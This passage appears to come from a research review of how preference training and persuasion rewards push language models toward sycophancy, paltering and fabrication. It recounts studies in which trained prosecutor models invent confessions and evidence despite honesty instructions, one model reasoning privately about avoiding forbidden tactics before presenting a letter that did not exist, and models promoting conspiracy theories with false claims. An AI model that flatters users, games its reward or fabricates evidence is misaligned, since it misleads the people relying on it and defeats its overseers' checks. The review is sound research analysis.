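Chandna and colleagues' control run doesn't quite establish that. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, and they found no reward hacking, which they define as reward rising while accuracy falls. But Wen and colleagues' main finding was that approval rose while accuracy barely changed, so a run that stayed near chance could still be consistent with it. Chandna and colleagues also reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests with human evaluators. For programming, they point out that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to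 384 tokens. That limit may have rewarded dense programs, which would be a more innocent explanation for the unreadable code.

Wen justified withholding the story from the reward model by saying that the human judges in the debate experiments had not seen it either. But those judges could rely on verified quotations, and in debates they also heard an opponent.

If a model cannot find the right answer and its scorer cannot recognize it, the model can improve its score only by arguing better. When the whole story was available, answering correctly was apparently the easier way to earn the reward, as it was for the solver that learned to ignore an instruction to give wrong answers. The original experiment is therefore poor evidence about RLHF in general, but better evidence about questions that are too hard for both the model and its scorer. However, its human evaluators had the whole story,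 and they still accepted many more false answers after training.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern with a wider range of misleading language. RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On a test set about a marketplace, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and *paltering*, which means misleading people with true statements. Checking each statement separately would not expose paltering, just as it would not expose Milgrom's salesman, who could mislead a naive buyer without lying.

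### Raters who like agreement

Raters can also reward a falsehood because the user already believes it. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues documented sycophancy in five AI assistants and looked for its source in human preference data. According to Shapira and colleagues, the study found that people tended to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that optimizing against a model of such preferences sometimes sacrificed truthfulness for agreement. Sharma and colleagues also tested whether sycophantic answers mislead people, but these tests were less natural because, as Wen and colleagues point out, they instructed the model to deceive.

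Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added either a wrong suggestion from the user or a challenge to the model's first answer, such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they had a model write 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The *reward tilt* is the average score of the endorsements minus the average score of the corrections. It was positive for roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

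So the rewards favoured correction on most prompts. The figure counts prompts without showing how large the tilt was, and the responses came from a model told to agree or disagree. But the tilt predicted how selection would affect freely written responses. As *N* grew, best-of-*N* chose more endorsements of the mistake on prompts with a positive tilt and fewer on prompts with a negative tilt. Selection can do little to increase endorsements if the original model almost never endorses the mistake.

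Agreeing answers can win most comparisons with corrections and still score lower on average, because scores also depend on how strongly raters prefer one answer to another. Suppose that agreeing answers beat ordinary corrections 60% of the time but lose to excellent corrections 99% of the time, and that one correction in ten is excellent. Agreeing answers then win 54% of all comparisons. Their Bradley–Terry score is 0.4 points above that of an ordinary correction and 4.6 points below that of an excellent one. The average correction therefore scores about 0.1 points higher than the average agreeing answer, so weak optimization would favour correction.

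Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. An agreeable answer may feel kinder, even to a rater who knows the user is wrong. Or the rater may share the user's misconception and mistake a correction for an error. If the second reason matters, rewards should favour sycophancy more when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They have not tested this conjecture.

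They also derive a correction that subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. In theory, this stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the model's behaviour as little as possible. But someone has to identify the prompts in which the user is wrong, which again requires an answer key. The model may also learn to exploit mistakes in the program that detects agreement.

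### What the preference data teach

Users are often right, so agreeing with them is often the right response. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, therefore separates cases by whether the user's claim was valid. A language model graded the responses in three sets of human comparisons. Anthropic's HH-RLHF comes from crowdworkers, Chatbot Arena from its visitors, and Community Alignment from annotators in five countries. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable response, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

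| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate, which they regard as evidence against the simple account that human feedback teaches models to flatter. The first row supports them, since ties were the most common result in all three sets. The preference for agreeing with valid factual claims may just be a preference for correct answers.

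The description fits Chatbot Arena less well, because its largest gap in the table is for moral and interpersonal claims that the graders labeled invalid. One example might be a one-sided account of a quarrel, where the user would welcome support but needs to hear the other side. The differences between the three sets suggest that who developers ask, and what they ask about, matters as much as any general human liking for agreement.

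This study is compatible with the measurements of reward tilt, because data can contain little net preference for agreement and still produce rewards that favour the user's mistake on a third of some set of prompts. Even raters who care only about accuracy will mostly reward agreement if users are usually right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that a model could generalize from this to agreeing with users who are wrong, but they did not train a model on the data to test this.

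Pressure to agree can also come from an AI judge. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had a language model write grading instructions for them. The instructions for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The team then trained a small model on an AI judge's grades, once with each value emphasized and once with its opposite emphasized. After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases with the values emphasized and 36.9% with their opposites emphasized. The gap was 0.3 points after 10 steps and 1.7 after 500, so it grew with selection pressure. When the 20 values were chosen at random, emphasizing a value sometimes raised inappropriate agreement and sometimes lowered it.

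### Agreement as a response to evidence

A model may also change its answer because it treats the user's statement as evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. It took multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly and added a claim that a particular wrong option was right. It attributed the claim to the user, to a neutral third party or to an apparently reliable source, such as an expert or a lookup tool.

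The models followed reliable sources much more often than they followed users. When the user and a reliable source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. Telling the models that only a private grader would see the answer, rather than the user, also made little difference. A model that was simply trying to please the user should have been more accurate with the private grader.

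However, the models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from the neutral third party. Using a private grader also cannot rule out approval training as the cause, because a habit learned from human ratings may persist when there is nobody to please. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad describe a sycophantic model as giving the user's word too much weight, and reward tilt could be one reason it does so.

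Their account implies that making a model less sycophantic may also make it more stubborn. In a test where half of the suggestions were correct, Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' suggestions and Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. When the same suggestions came from a credible source, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also ignored most of the users' correct suggestions. These rates combine correct and wrong suggestions, so they don't show which model ended up more accurate. That depends on how much more often each model accepts correct suggestions than wrong ones.

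Instructions against sycophancy reduced both kinds of updating. In two small open models, the researchers also removed 1,000 of the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that contributed most to sycophantic answers. The models then deferred less to users, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. Their general abilities stayed largely intact.

The results in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) are compatible with this, although they appear to conflict with it. The researchers found that agreeing with a user's false claim and agreeing with a true one correspond to different patterns of activity inside a model, and that they could strengthen or weaken one with little effect on the other. However, they studied questions to which the model already knew the answer, so agreeing with a true claim required no change of mind, unlike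 accepting a correction. They also found that praise for the user was separate from both kinds of agreement, so a developer who trains a model to stop flattering people cannot assume that it will contradict them when they are wrong.

### Feedback from users

*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia cite OpenAI's explanation that such a change happened because training had given too much weight to short-term preference signals.

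Chandna and colleagues limit their criticism to feedback from paid annotators. They accept that optimizing for the feedback users give on their own conversations has already given deployed systems an incentive to mislead people. The conjecture about raters and prompt writers predicts the most sycophancy with user feedback, because the person who holds the mistaken belief also rates the reply. The GPT-4o episode fits that prediction, although a single incident with no comparison group cannot confirm it.

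Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 more recent models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, on 3,298 messages designed to invite agreement. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, depending on the model. On average, models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who signalled that they did not want disagreement, compared with 14% of messages from users who seemed open to it.

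Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message increased inappropriate agreement in every model. The average increase was 7 points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect. The messages came from invented users and were meant to be difficult, so the rates do not estimate how often the models behave this way in ordinary conversations.

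### How agreeable answers change beliefs

An agreeable chatbot can mislead a perfectly rational user without saying anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows this for a user who asks for examples to test a guess. If the chatbot picks examples that fit the guess, and the user thinks it picked them at random, the user will take each one as independent confirmation.

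Suppose the user is trying to find the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6 and thinks "even numbers rising by two" and "any even numbers" equally likely. Suppose also that only one in a hundred sequences of even numbers rises by two. She guesses the narrow rule, and the chatbot offers 8-10-12. She mistakes this for a random draw from the sequences that fit the true rule. Such a draw would be a hundred times more likely under the narrow rule, so her confidence in that rule rises from 50% to 99%. If she had guessed the broad rule, the chatbot would probably have offered a sequence that ruled out the narrow one. If half of such users guess each rule, nearly all become confident, but their average belief in the narrow rule stays at 50%, so as a group they learn nothing.

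Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people. The true rule was that all three numbers are even. Participants saw 2-4-6 and then two more sequences from GPT-5.1, and each time they guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

| Sequences the chatbot gave | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
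| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Left to the chatbot | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Without instructions on how to choose examples, the chatbot had about the same effect as one told to confirm the user's guess. About five times as many people found the rule when the sequences were random. In a fifth group, whose chatbot was told to praise the user's thinking, 11.8% found the rule. That is no worse than with the uninstructed chatbot, so the choice of examples may matter more than a flattering tone. The task was abstract and low-stakes, so people may respond differently when a chatbot confirms their political views or their side of a quarrel.

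Batista and Griffiths also summarize two experiments on more personal subjects. In one, by Steve Rathje and colleagues, short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and participants rated the sycophantic responses as higher in quality. In the other, by Myra Cheng and colleagues, a sycophantic model made people more convinced that they were right in a conflict and less willing to repair it, and participants trusted that model more and thought it less biased. Training a model on ratings from such participants would reward it for the answers that had misled them.

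## Optimizing directly for changed beliefs

People who rate a chatbot's answers usually have no stake in which answer it gives, but advertisers, campaigners and prosecutors start with a conclusion and want to persuade others of it. A model trained to do this has to defend the conclusion it is given, so researchers mostly measure whether its statements stay accurate.

### Prosecutors with a fixed list of evidence

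Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained language models to act as prosecutors in trials from 1674 to 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each trial comes with a fixed list of evidence, so the prosecutor's claims can be checked. The researchers used 1,121 cases for training and 100 for testing.

The prosecutor sees the whole list and always argues for conviction, and there is no defence lawyer. A juror, played by a larger model, knows the background of the case but learns about the evidence only from the prosecutor. They talk for three rounds, and after each round the juror gives a probability that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor's reward is the final probability minus the starting one, plus a small bonus for using the right format. The set-up was loosely inspired by Kamenica and Gentzkow's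 prosecutor, who had to report his findings truthfully, whereas these prosecutors can lie.

The two main models had 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. A stubborn juror started out 10% sure of guilt and had instructions to demand overwhelming evidence. Over 100 training steps, the smaller model's average shift in this juror's belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86, and the larger model's rose from 0.37 to 0.86. After training, both models therefore left the juror about 96% sure of guilt on average. The evidence was the same before and after training, so the improvement came from how the models presented it and what they added to it.

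Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. After training against the stubborn juror, the smaller model fabricated at least one claim in nearly every game, compared with 73% of games after training against a juror who started at 50%. Fabrication also increased in two settings the models had not trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

In one theft case, a constable had found a sailor's missing clothes under a bed in a back room. After the first round, the juror put the chance of guilt at 45%, citing the lack of a confession or eyewitness. In the second round, the trained prosecutor responded to these objections by inventing a note in which one of the defendants confessed. It also described surveillance video from a pub, with times to the minute, although the trial took place no later than 1913.

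Wei and colleagues found that a language model could not reliably spot fabrications when simply asked to, so they gave it the numbered items of evidence and the case background and had it sort the prosecutor's claims. A claim counted as fabricated only if it introduced a specific, checkable fact that appeared in none of the items, such as a named person, a document, a date or a quantity. Unjustified inferences did not count, and distortions of real evidence went into a separate category. Doubtful cases did not count either, so the method should undercount fabrications.

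Human reviewers agreed with 95% of the model's verdicts on whether each of 11 objectionable strategies appeared in 30 games. This check was limited because the reviewers saw the model's verdicts, and because none of the 30 games came from models trained on belief shift alone, which fabricated the most. It also did not test the number of fabrications per game.

The juror had little protection against invented evidence. Wei and colleagues told it that the prosecutor might withhold evidence but that whatever he revealed was "always true". Milgrom assumed the same of his salesman, but nothing in this experiment enforced it. By contrast, Khan and colleagues' debates had a quotation checker and an informed opponent. A juror who trusts the instructions has good reason to believe a signed confession. The experiment is strong evidence that training will find an unguarded weakness, but it shows little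 about how well fabrication would work on listeners who can check the evidence.

The prosecutor was also told to be honest, but training overrode that instruction. Kenton and colleagues' solver had likewise learned to ignore an instruction, which in its case was to give wrong answers. For the prosecutor, inventing evidence was the easier way to win.

### Lies, mistakes and good arguments

To see which strategies the reward favoured, Wei and colleagues labelled 8,800 games for 42 persuasion strategies. They classed 31 as acceptable and 11 as *misaligned* because they distort the facts or coerce the listener, for example by telling the juror what probability to believe or by misstating the burden of proof. They then correlated each strategy's use with the juror's final belief, after removing average differences between cases and between models and prompts. Otherwise, a strategy could look effective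 just because prosecutors used it in easy cases.

False information, misrepresentation and dictating the juror's belief had some of the strongest positive correlations with the juror's final belief, but logical argument was also positively correlated with it. The reward therefore encourages sound reasoning as well as invented confessions. Invention may have grown so much because a prosecutor can do only so much with a fixed list of evidence but can invent an unlimited amount. The correlations don't establish what caused the juror to change its mind, though, because a prosecutor who makes up a document may then reason from it logically.

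A fabricated claim can be a lie or a mistake. To tell which, Wei and colleagues collected fabrications from the beginning, middle and end of training and asked the models whether each one was true. In one version, they gave the model only the case, the evidence and the claim. In the other, they returned it to the point in the conversation just before it made the claim, where the judge interrupted with a question it had to answer truthfully. A model that recognizes that its claim has no support was probably lying when it made it, while one that accepts the claim as true may have made it up without noticing.

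Both kinds occurred. Fabrications from late in training were easier to recognize, which suggests that they had become more blatant. But when models from different stages judged the same claims, those from late in training made more mistakes, so training had apparently made them worse at telling what was in the evidence. The models also made more mistakes when they were questioned back in the conversation. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the pressure of the role, but a model that lies to the court may also lie when the court questions it.

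When training included an additional objective for recognizing fabrications, the models identified invented claims almost perfectly but used misaligned strategies about as often as before. Failure to recognize fabrications is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the models produce them.

### Remedies that changed the reward

Before any training on belief shift, telling the models which strategies were forbidden reduced misaligned strategies by 6% in the smaller model and 14% in the larger one. Fine-tuning the models on 614 games without misaligned strategies reduced their use further. Both effects faded once training rewarded belief shift alone. One model listed the forbidden strategies in its private reasoning, promised to avoid them and then presented a letter that did not exist.

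Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned strategy the model used worked better. If a juror starts at 10%, using three such strategies cancels the largest possible gain. The table shows the results after 200 steps, for the smaller and then the larger model. In both versions, the prompt also listed the allowed and forbidden strategies.

| | Misaligned strategies per game | Belief shift |
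|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | −56.7%, −55.3% | +27.3%, +26.0% |
| Penalty after fine-tuning on GPT-5.4-mini's clean games | −72.1%, −60.5% | +31.0%, +48.5% |

In the original runs without a penalty, the belief shift had risen by 76% and 132%, so honesty limited the gain in persuasiveness but did not eliminate it. In the sailor's clothes case, a model trained with the penalty raised the juror's belief to 35% in the first round and 82% in the second, and won a conviction without the confession or the video.

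The penalty reduced coercion more than distortion, perhaps partly because it depended on whether a game contained any false information, not how much, so inventing a second witness added no further penalty. The prosecutor could also omit evidence that favoured the defendant without being penalised. The 31 acceptable strategies include appeals to fear, time pressure and confirming people's existing beliefs, none of which depends on the defendant being guilty. Most importantly, the method requires a complete list of the evidence, which a developer would not have for most political or commercial claims.

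A simulated juror may also respond differently from a person. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgments about persuasion with the effect of the same kind of arguments on people and found only slight agreement. The models gave more weight to signs of credibility than people did, and less to novelty and emotion. If the juror did the same, it may have been especially easy to persuade with the handwriting experts and bank records that the trained prosecutors invented.

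### Rivals who never answer each other

Competition could in principle penalize this kind of invention. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), two models each wrote a message about the same product, election candidate or news event. A simulated audience of 20 characters, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose the one it preferred. The researchers trained models on the winning messages and, in one version, also on predicting the audience's comments. The models were instructed to stay truthful.

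The table shows the results of that second version for two 8-billion-parameter models, on 1,024 new items per task. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50%. GPT-4o judged which messages were misleading, and its judgments mostly matched human ones in a check of 100 messages.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate | Messages with false or misleading claims |
|---|---|---|
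| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 points | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | +5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |

El and Zou emphasize relative changes, such as a 188.6% increase in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts. In absolute terms, the number of posts containing disinformation rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024. With the simpler training method, about five more of Qwen's sales pitches contained misrepresentation, a 57% increase, and its win rate hardly changed. Llama's posts became more popular and more accurate.

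The pattern also depended on the audience. When the simulated characters had only demographic profiles instead of biographies, training again raised win rates, and misrepresentation in sales and populist rhetoric in campaigns still increased, but election disinformation did not increase on average. Even so, the models became somewhat less accurate without facing a stubborn listener or being rewarded for a large change of belief.

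People also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the untrained model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. False claims can't explain most of that advantage, since only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches contained a misrepresentation. The model had probably learned mostly ordinary salesmanship, though it occasionally made up details. One pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product listing did not mention the material. El and Zou acknowledge that real customers can draw on outside knowledge and may punish a seller who makes things up.

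In a debate, an opponent could have pointed out that the listing doesn't mention silicone. Here, neither model could see or reply to the other's message, so neither could win by exposing a false claim. Both were also promoting the same product, unlike the competing drug makers discussed earlier. Arnesen and colleagues' judges did almost as well without replies, but they heard a case for each answer, while a customer who reads two pitches for one watch case hears no argument against buying it. This competition is closer to best-of-*N* with a fixed side, where *N* is two, than to a debate.

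### Political conversations with real people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on human listeners. It had 76,977 participants in the UK, who talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The model argued for an assigned position, and conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no such conversation. In a follow-up with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect on agreement remained after a month.

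The researchers used GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims. They counted claims that scored above 50 out of 100 as accurate, and 81% did. For a sample of 198 messages, GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. All of those messages came from one version of GPT-4o, so the check is less informative about ratings of the other models' messages.

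Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight ways of instructing a model to persuade, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Telling the model to provide many facts and much evidence worked best. It shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when the model was told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Across the eight prompts, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The researchers call the number of such claims *information density* and estimate that it accounts for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all their conditions.

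Even when listeners respond to evidence, optimizing for persuasion may not favour the truth. Among the most persuasive models, prompts that asked for more facts made the facts less accurate. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 made more than 25 claims per conversation with this kind of prompt and fewer than 10 with others, but the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another. This is probably because a model that has to produce many facts soon runs out of those it can state accurately, and the listener cannot check 25 claims in a nine-minute conversation.

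The table compares three other changes. The first two are averages for two open Llama models.

| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing each reply with a reward model | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

For the first change, the researchers trained a reward model to predict how far a conversation would change someone's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one. This is best-of-*N* again, with no reward for accuracy. The method added about one claim per conversation, and a smaller share of the claims were accurate. It increased persuasion much less for the developers' own finished models, by 0.63 points on average, possibly because their replies to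 the same message were too similar for the choice to make much difference.

Fine-tuning instead trained the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier study. Hackenburg and colleagues do not explain why this improved accuracy but not persuasion. Fine-tuning may have selected only weakly for persuasive arguments. Whether a conversation changes someone's mind depends heavily on the person, so the most successful conversations may not have contained much better arguments than the rest. The reward model, by contrast, compared replies to the same person at the same point in a conversation. Some of the fine-tuning conversations also came from GPT-4o, so the Llama models may have become more careful by imitating it.

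Fine-tuning on persuasive text can, however, make a model more persuasive. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found that it increased attitude change among 835 participants by 0.30 standard deviations, compared with a model trained only on conspiracy texts. Further training on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments made no significant difference. The researchers did not check whether the arguments were accurate.

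Hackenburg and colleagues also identified the 500 conversations that should have been most persuasive, given the model, the prompt and the other conditions.

| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives about 0.9 inaccurate claims in an average conversation and 6.6 in the most persuasive ones. The number of accurate claims also rises, from 4.7 to 15.5. The most persuasive conversations therefore contained over three times as many accurate claims and about seven times as many inaccurate ones. The study cannot show whether participants in these conversations ended up with better-informed opinions, because that depends on which claims mattered and what the model left out.

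The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict greater persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The first test is weak because the instruction changed accuracy so little. Still, the results suggest that the falsehoods were a by-product of making more claims, and that accurate claims might have been equally persuasive.

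For the prosecutors at the Old Bailey, by contrast, inventing evidence was one of the strategies most closely associated with success. This may be because they had fewer true facts to use. A model can say thousands of accurate things about housing or immigration, so with better knowledge it could be just as persuasive without making anything up, but a prosecutor whose list contains no confession can only get one by inventing it.

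Persuasiveness and accuracy sometimes rose together. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave open models of different sizes the same conversational training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to build a model added about 1.8 points of persuasion. But the pattern did not hold for the developers' own models, which had different and mostly undisclosed training. In one of the studies, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about 13 percentage points more than for GPT-3.5, which was released over two years earlier.

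## Whether people are easier to persuade of true claims than of false ones

The political questions in those conversations had no agreed right answer, so the researchers could check a model's claims but not its conclusion. To measure the truth advantage, researchers need a persuader who argues for true conclusions with some listeners and for false ones with others. They can do this with conspiracy theories and quiz questions.

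### Conversations about conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Only those who rated it between 25 and 75 went on to talk with a language model, which argued for or against the theory. They then rated the theory again. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so a model arguing against a theory was nearly always on the correct side.

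The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, and the second used the standard version. The prompt allowed both to invent evidence. In the third experiment, the standard model was told to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth used four newer models, which were again allowed to invent evidence. The table leaves out one of these, GPT-5.2, because it mostly refused to promote the theories.

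| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, instructed to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

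In the first two experiments, the model moved people's beliefs roughly equally far in both directions. Both experiments were large enough to rule out a big difference, as their 95% confidence intervals allow a truth advantage of at most 1 point in the first and 3.6 points in the second. Of the newer models, Claude was better at promoting theories and Gemini was better at debunking them.

False claims do not seem to have been essential to promotion. Claude raised belief more than Gemini did, although the share of its claims that were false was less than half of Gemini's. In the quarter of promoting conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second. The model could mislead people by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which is another case of paltering.

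Participants in the first two experiments also rated the promoting model's arguments as stronger and more informative than the debunking model's. Costello and colleagues suggest this is partly because people had chosen theories they found half credible, so the debunking model had to challenge their judgment. One pooled result in the paper shows the opposite ranking, so it is unclear how general this preference is. If it is real, training on such ratings would favour the false side even though both sides are equally persuasive.

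The choice of participants may explain why the truth advantage was so small. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found mixed results until its analysis accounted for people's initial confidence. The estimated truth advantage was then about 1 percentage point for people who began 50% confident and about 17 points for those who began 90% confident. On a second measure of persuasion, the figures were 5 and 14. People who are confidently right may have more evidence for their view than people who are confidently wrong, which would make them harder to argue out of it. Costello and colleagues admitted only people who were uncertain, among whom this difference would matter least.

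However, the persuaders in the other study conceded much more often when defending a false position. As with Khan and colleagues' debaters, some of the advantage of true claims may arise because models argue less readily for falsehoods, not because listeners recognize the truth.

### Where debunking did better

Debunking and promotion changed beliefs by the same amount on average, but debunking produced more large changes and promotion produced more small ones. In the first experiment, 16% of participants moved at least 40 points when the model debunked their theory, compared with 7% when the model promoted it. Debunking thus persuaded a minority to largely abandon their theory, while promotion mostly convinced people that the theory might have some truth to it. The pattern was the same with the later models.

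Some of this may come from the scale. Participants who start above 60 can't rise by 40 points, and those who start below 40 can't fall by 40. The average starting point was 55, above the midpoint, so more people probably lacked room to rise than to fall.

The instruction to be accurate had a larger effect. It cut the rise in belief from promotion by about two-thirds and left debunking roughly as effective as before. In 14.8% of the promoting conversations, the model did not argue for the theory, often because laying out accurate facts led it to argue against the theory instead. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop in promotion largely to these conversations, but a rough calculation from these figures puts the rise in belief in the remaining conversations at only about 8 points, compared with 11.9 without the instruction. On that estimate,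 weaker arguments account for slightly more than half of the drop.

GPT-5.2 behaved similarly without any such instruction. It argued for the theory in only 21.4% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and against it in 62.5%. Belief in the theory fell by an average of 14 points. This is encouraging about what developers can achieve, but it doesn't show that people are easier to persuade of true claims, because the model did not argue equally hard for both sides. The listeners who talked with Claude, Gemini and Grok showed no comparable resistance to the theory.

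The clearest asymmetry was in what people were willing to say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. Debunking reduced the share of people willing to post in favour of the theory by 23.9 percentage points and raised the share willing to post against it by 22.2. Promotion raised the share willing to post in favour by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, though neither increase was quite statistically significant. It made no detectable difference with Gemini. In conversations where the model argued as instructed, debunking shifted the posts about three times as much as promotion did.

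Debunking had this advantage even among people whose own belief had not moved towards the model's position. Costello and colleagues think people may be more careful about sharing claims that could turn out to be false, because sharing a falsehood can damage their reputation. For ethical reasons nobody published a post, so the result concerns only what people intended to do.

### A quiz with money at stake

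In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used questions with definite answers and paid people to get them right. In their first experiment, with 1,242 participants, quiz takers answered ten two-choice questions, either alone or while chatting with a persuader, who was another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader the correct or the wrong answer, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the assigned answer. Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

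| Persuader | Accuracy when arguing for the correct answer | Accuracy when arguing for the wrong answer | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Person | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% |

Truth had an advantage when persuasion is measured as a share of the answers that could be changed, because wrong beliefs were about twice as easy to change as right ones. People would have got 29.8% of answers wrong alone, and a truthful Claude corrected a net 41% of these. They would have got the other 70.2% right, and a deceptive Claude overturned 22% of these. For human persuaders, the figures are 26% and 11%. Claude still lowered accuracy by more when deceptive (15.1 points) than it raised it when truthful (12.2 points), because there were more right answers to overturn than wrong ones to correct.

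That advantage did not make the quiz takers more accurate overall. Their initial answers were mostly right, so the smaller share of correct answers that deception overturned was enough to cancel the gain. Likewise, the judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example was no more accurate after listening to the prosecutor.

Claude's advantage over human persuaders was also larger when both argued for the wrong answer. In that case, quiz takers followed Claude 10.3 percentage points more often than they followed a human persuader, compared with 3.5 points more often when both argued for the correct answer. People already followed the human persuader about 85% of the time when the answer was correct, so Claude had little room to do better.

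In a second experiment, which used a different model, DeepSeek v3, quiz takers' accuracy was 75.3% when they answered alone, 83.6% when the model was truthful, and 57.8% when it was deceptive. The average of the last two is 70.7%, almost five points below their accuracy alone, so these quiz takers trusted the model more than they should have.

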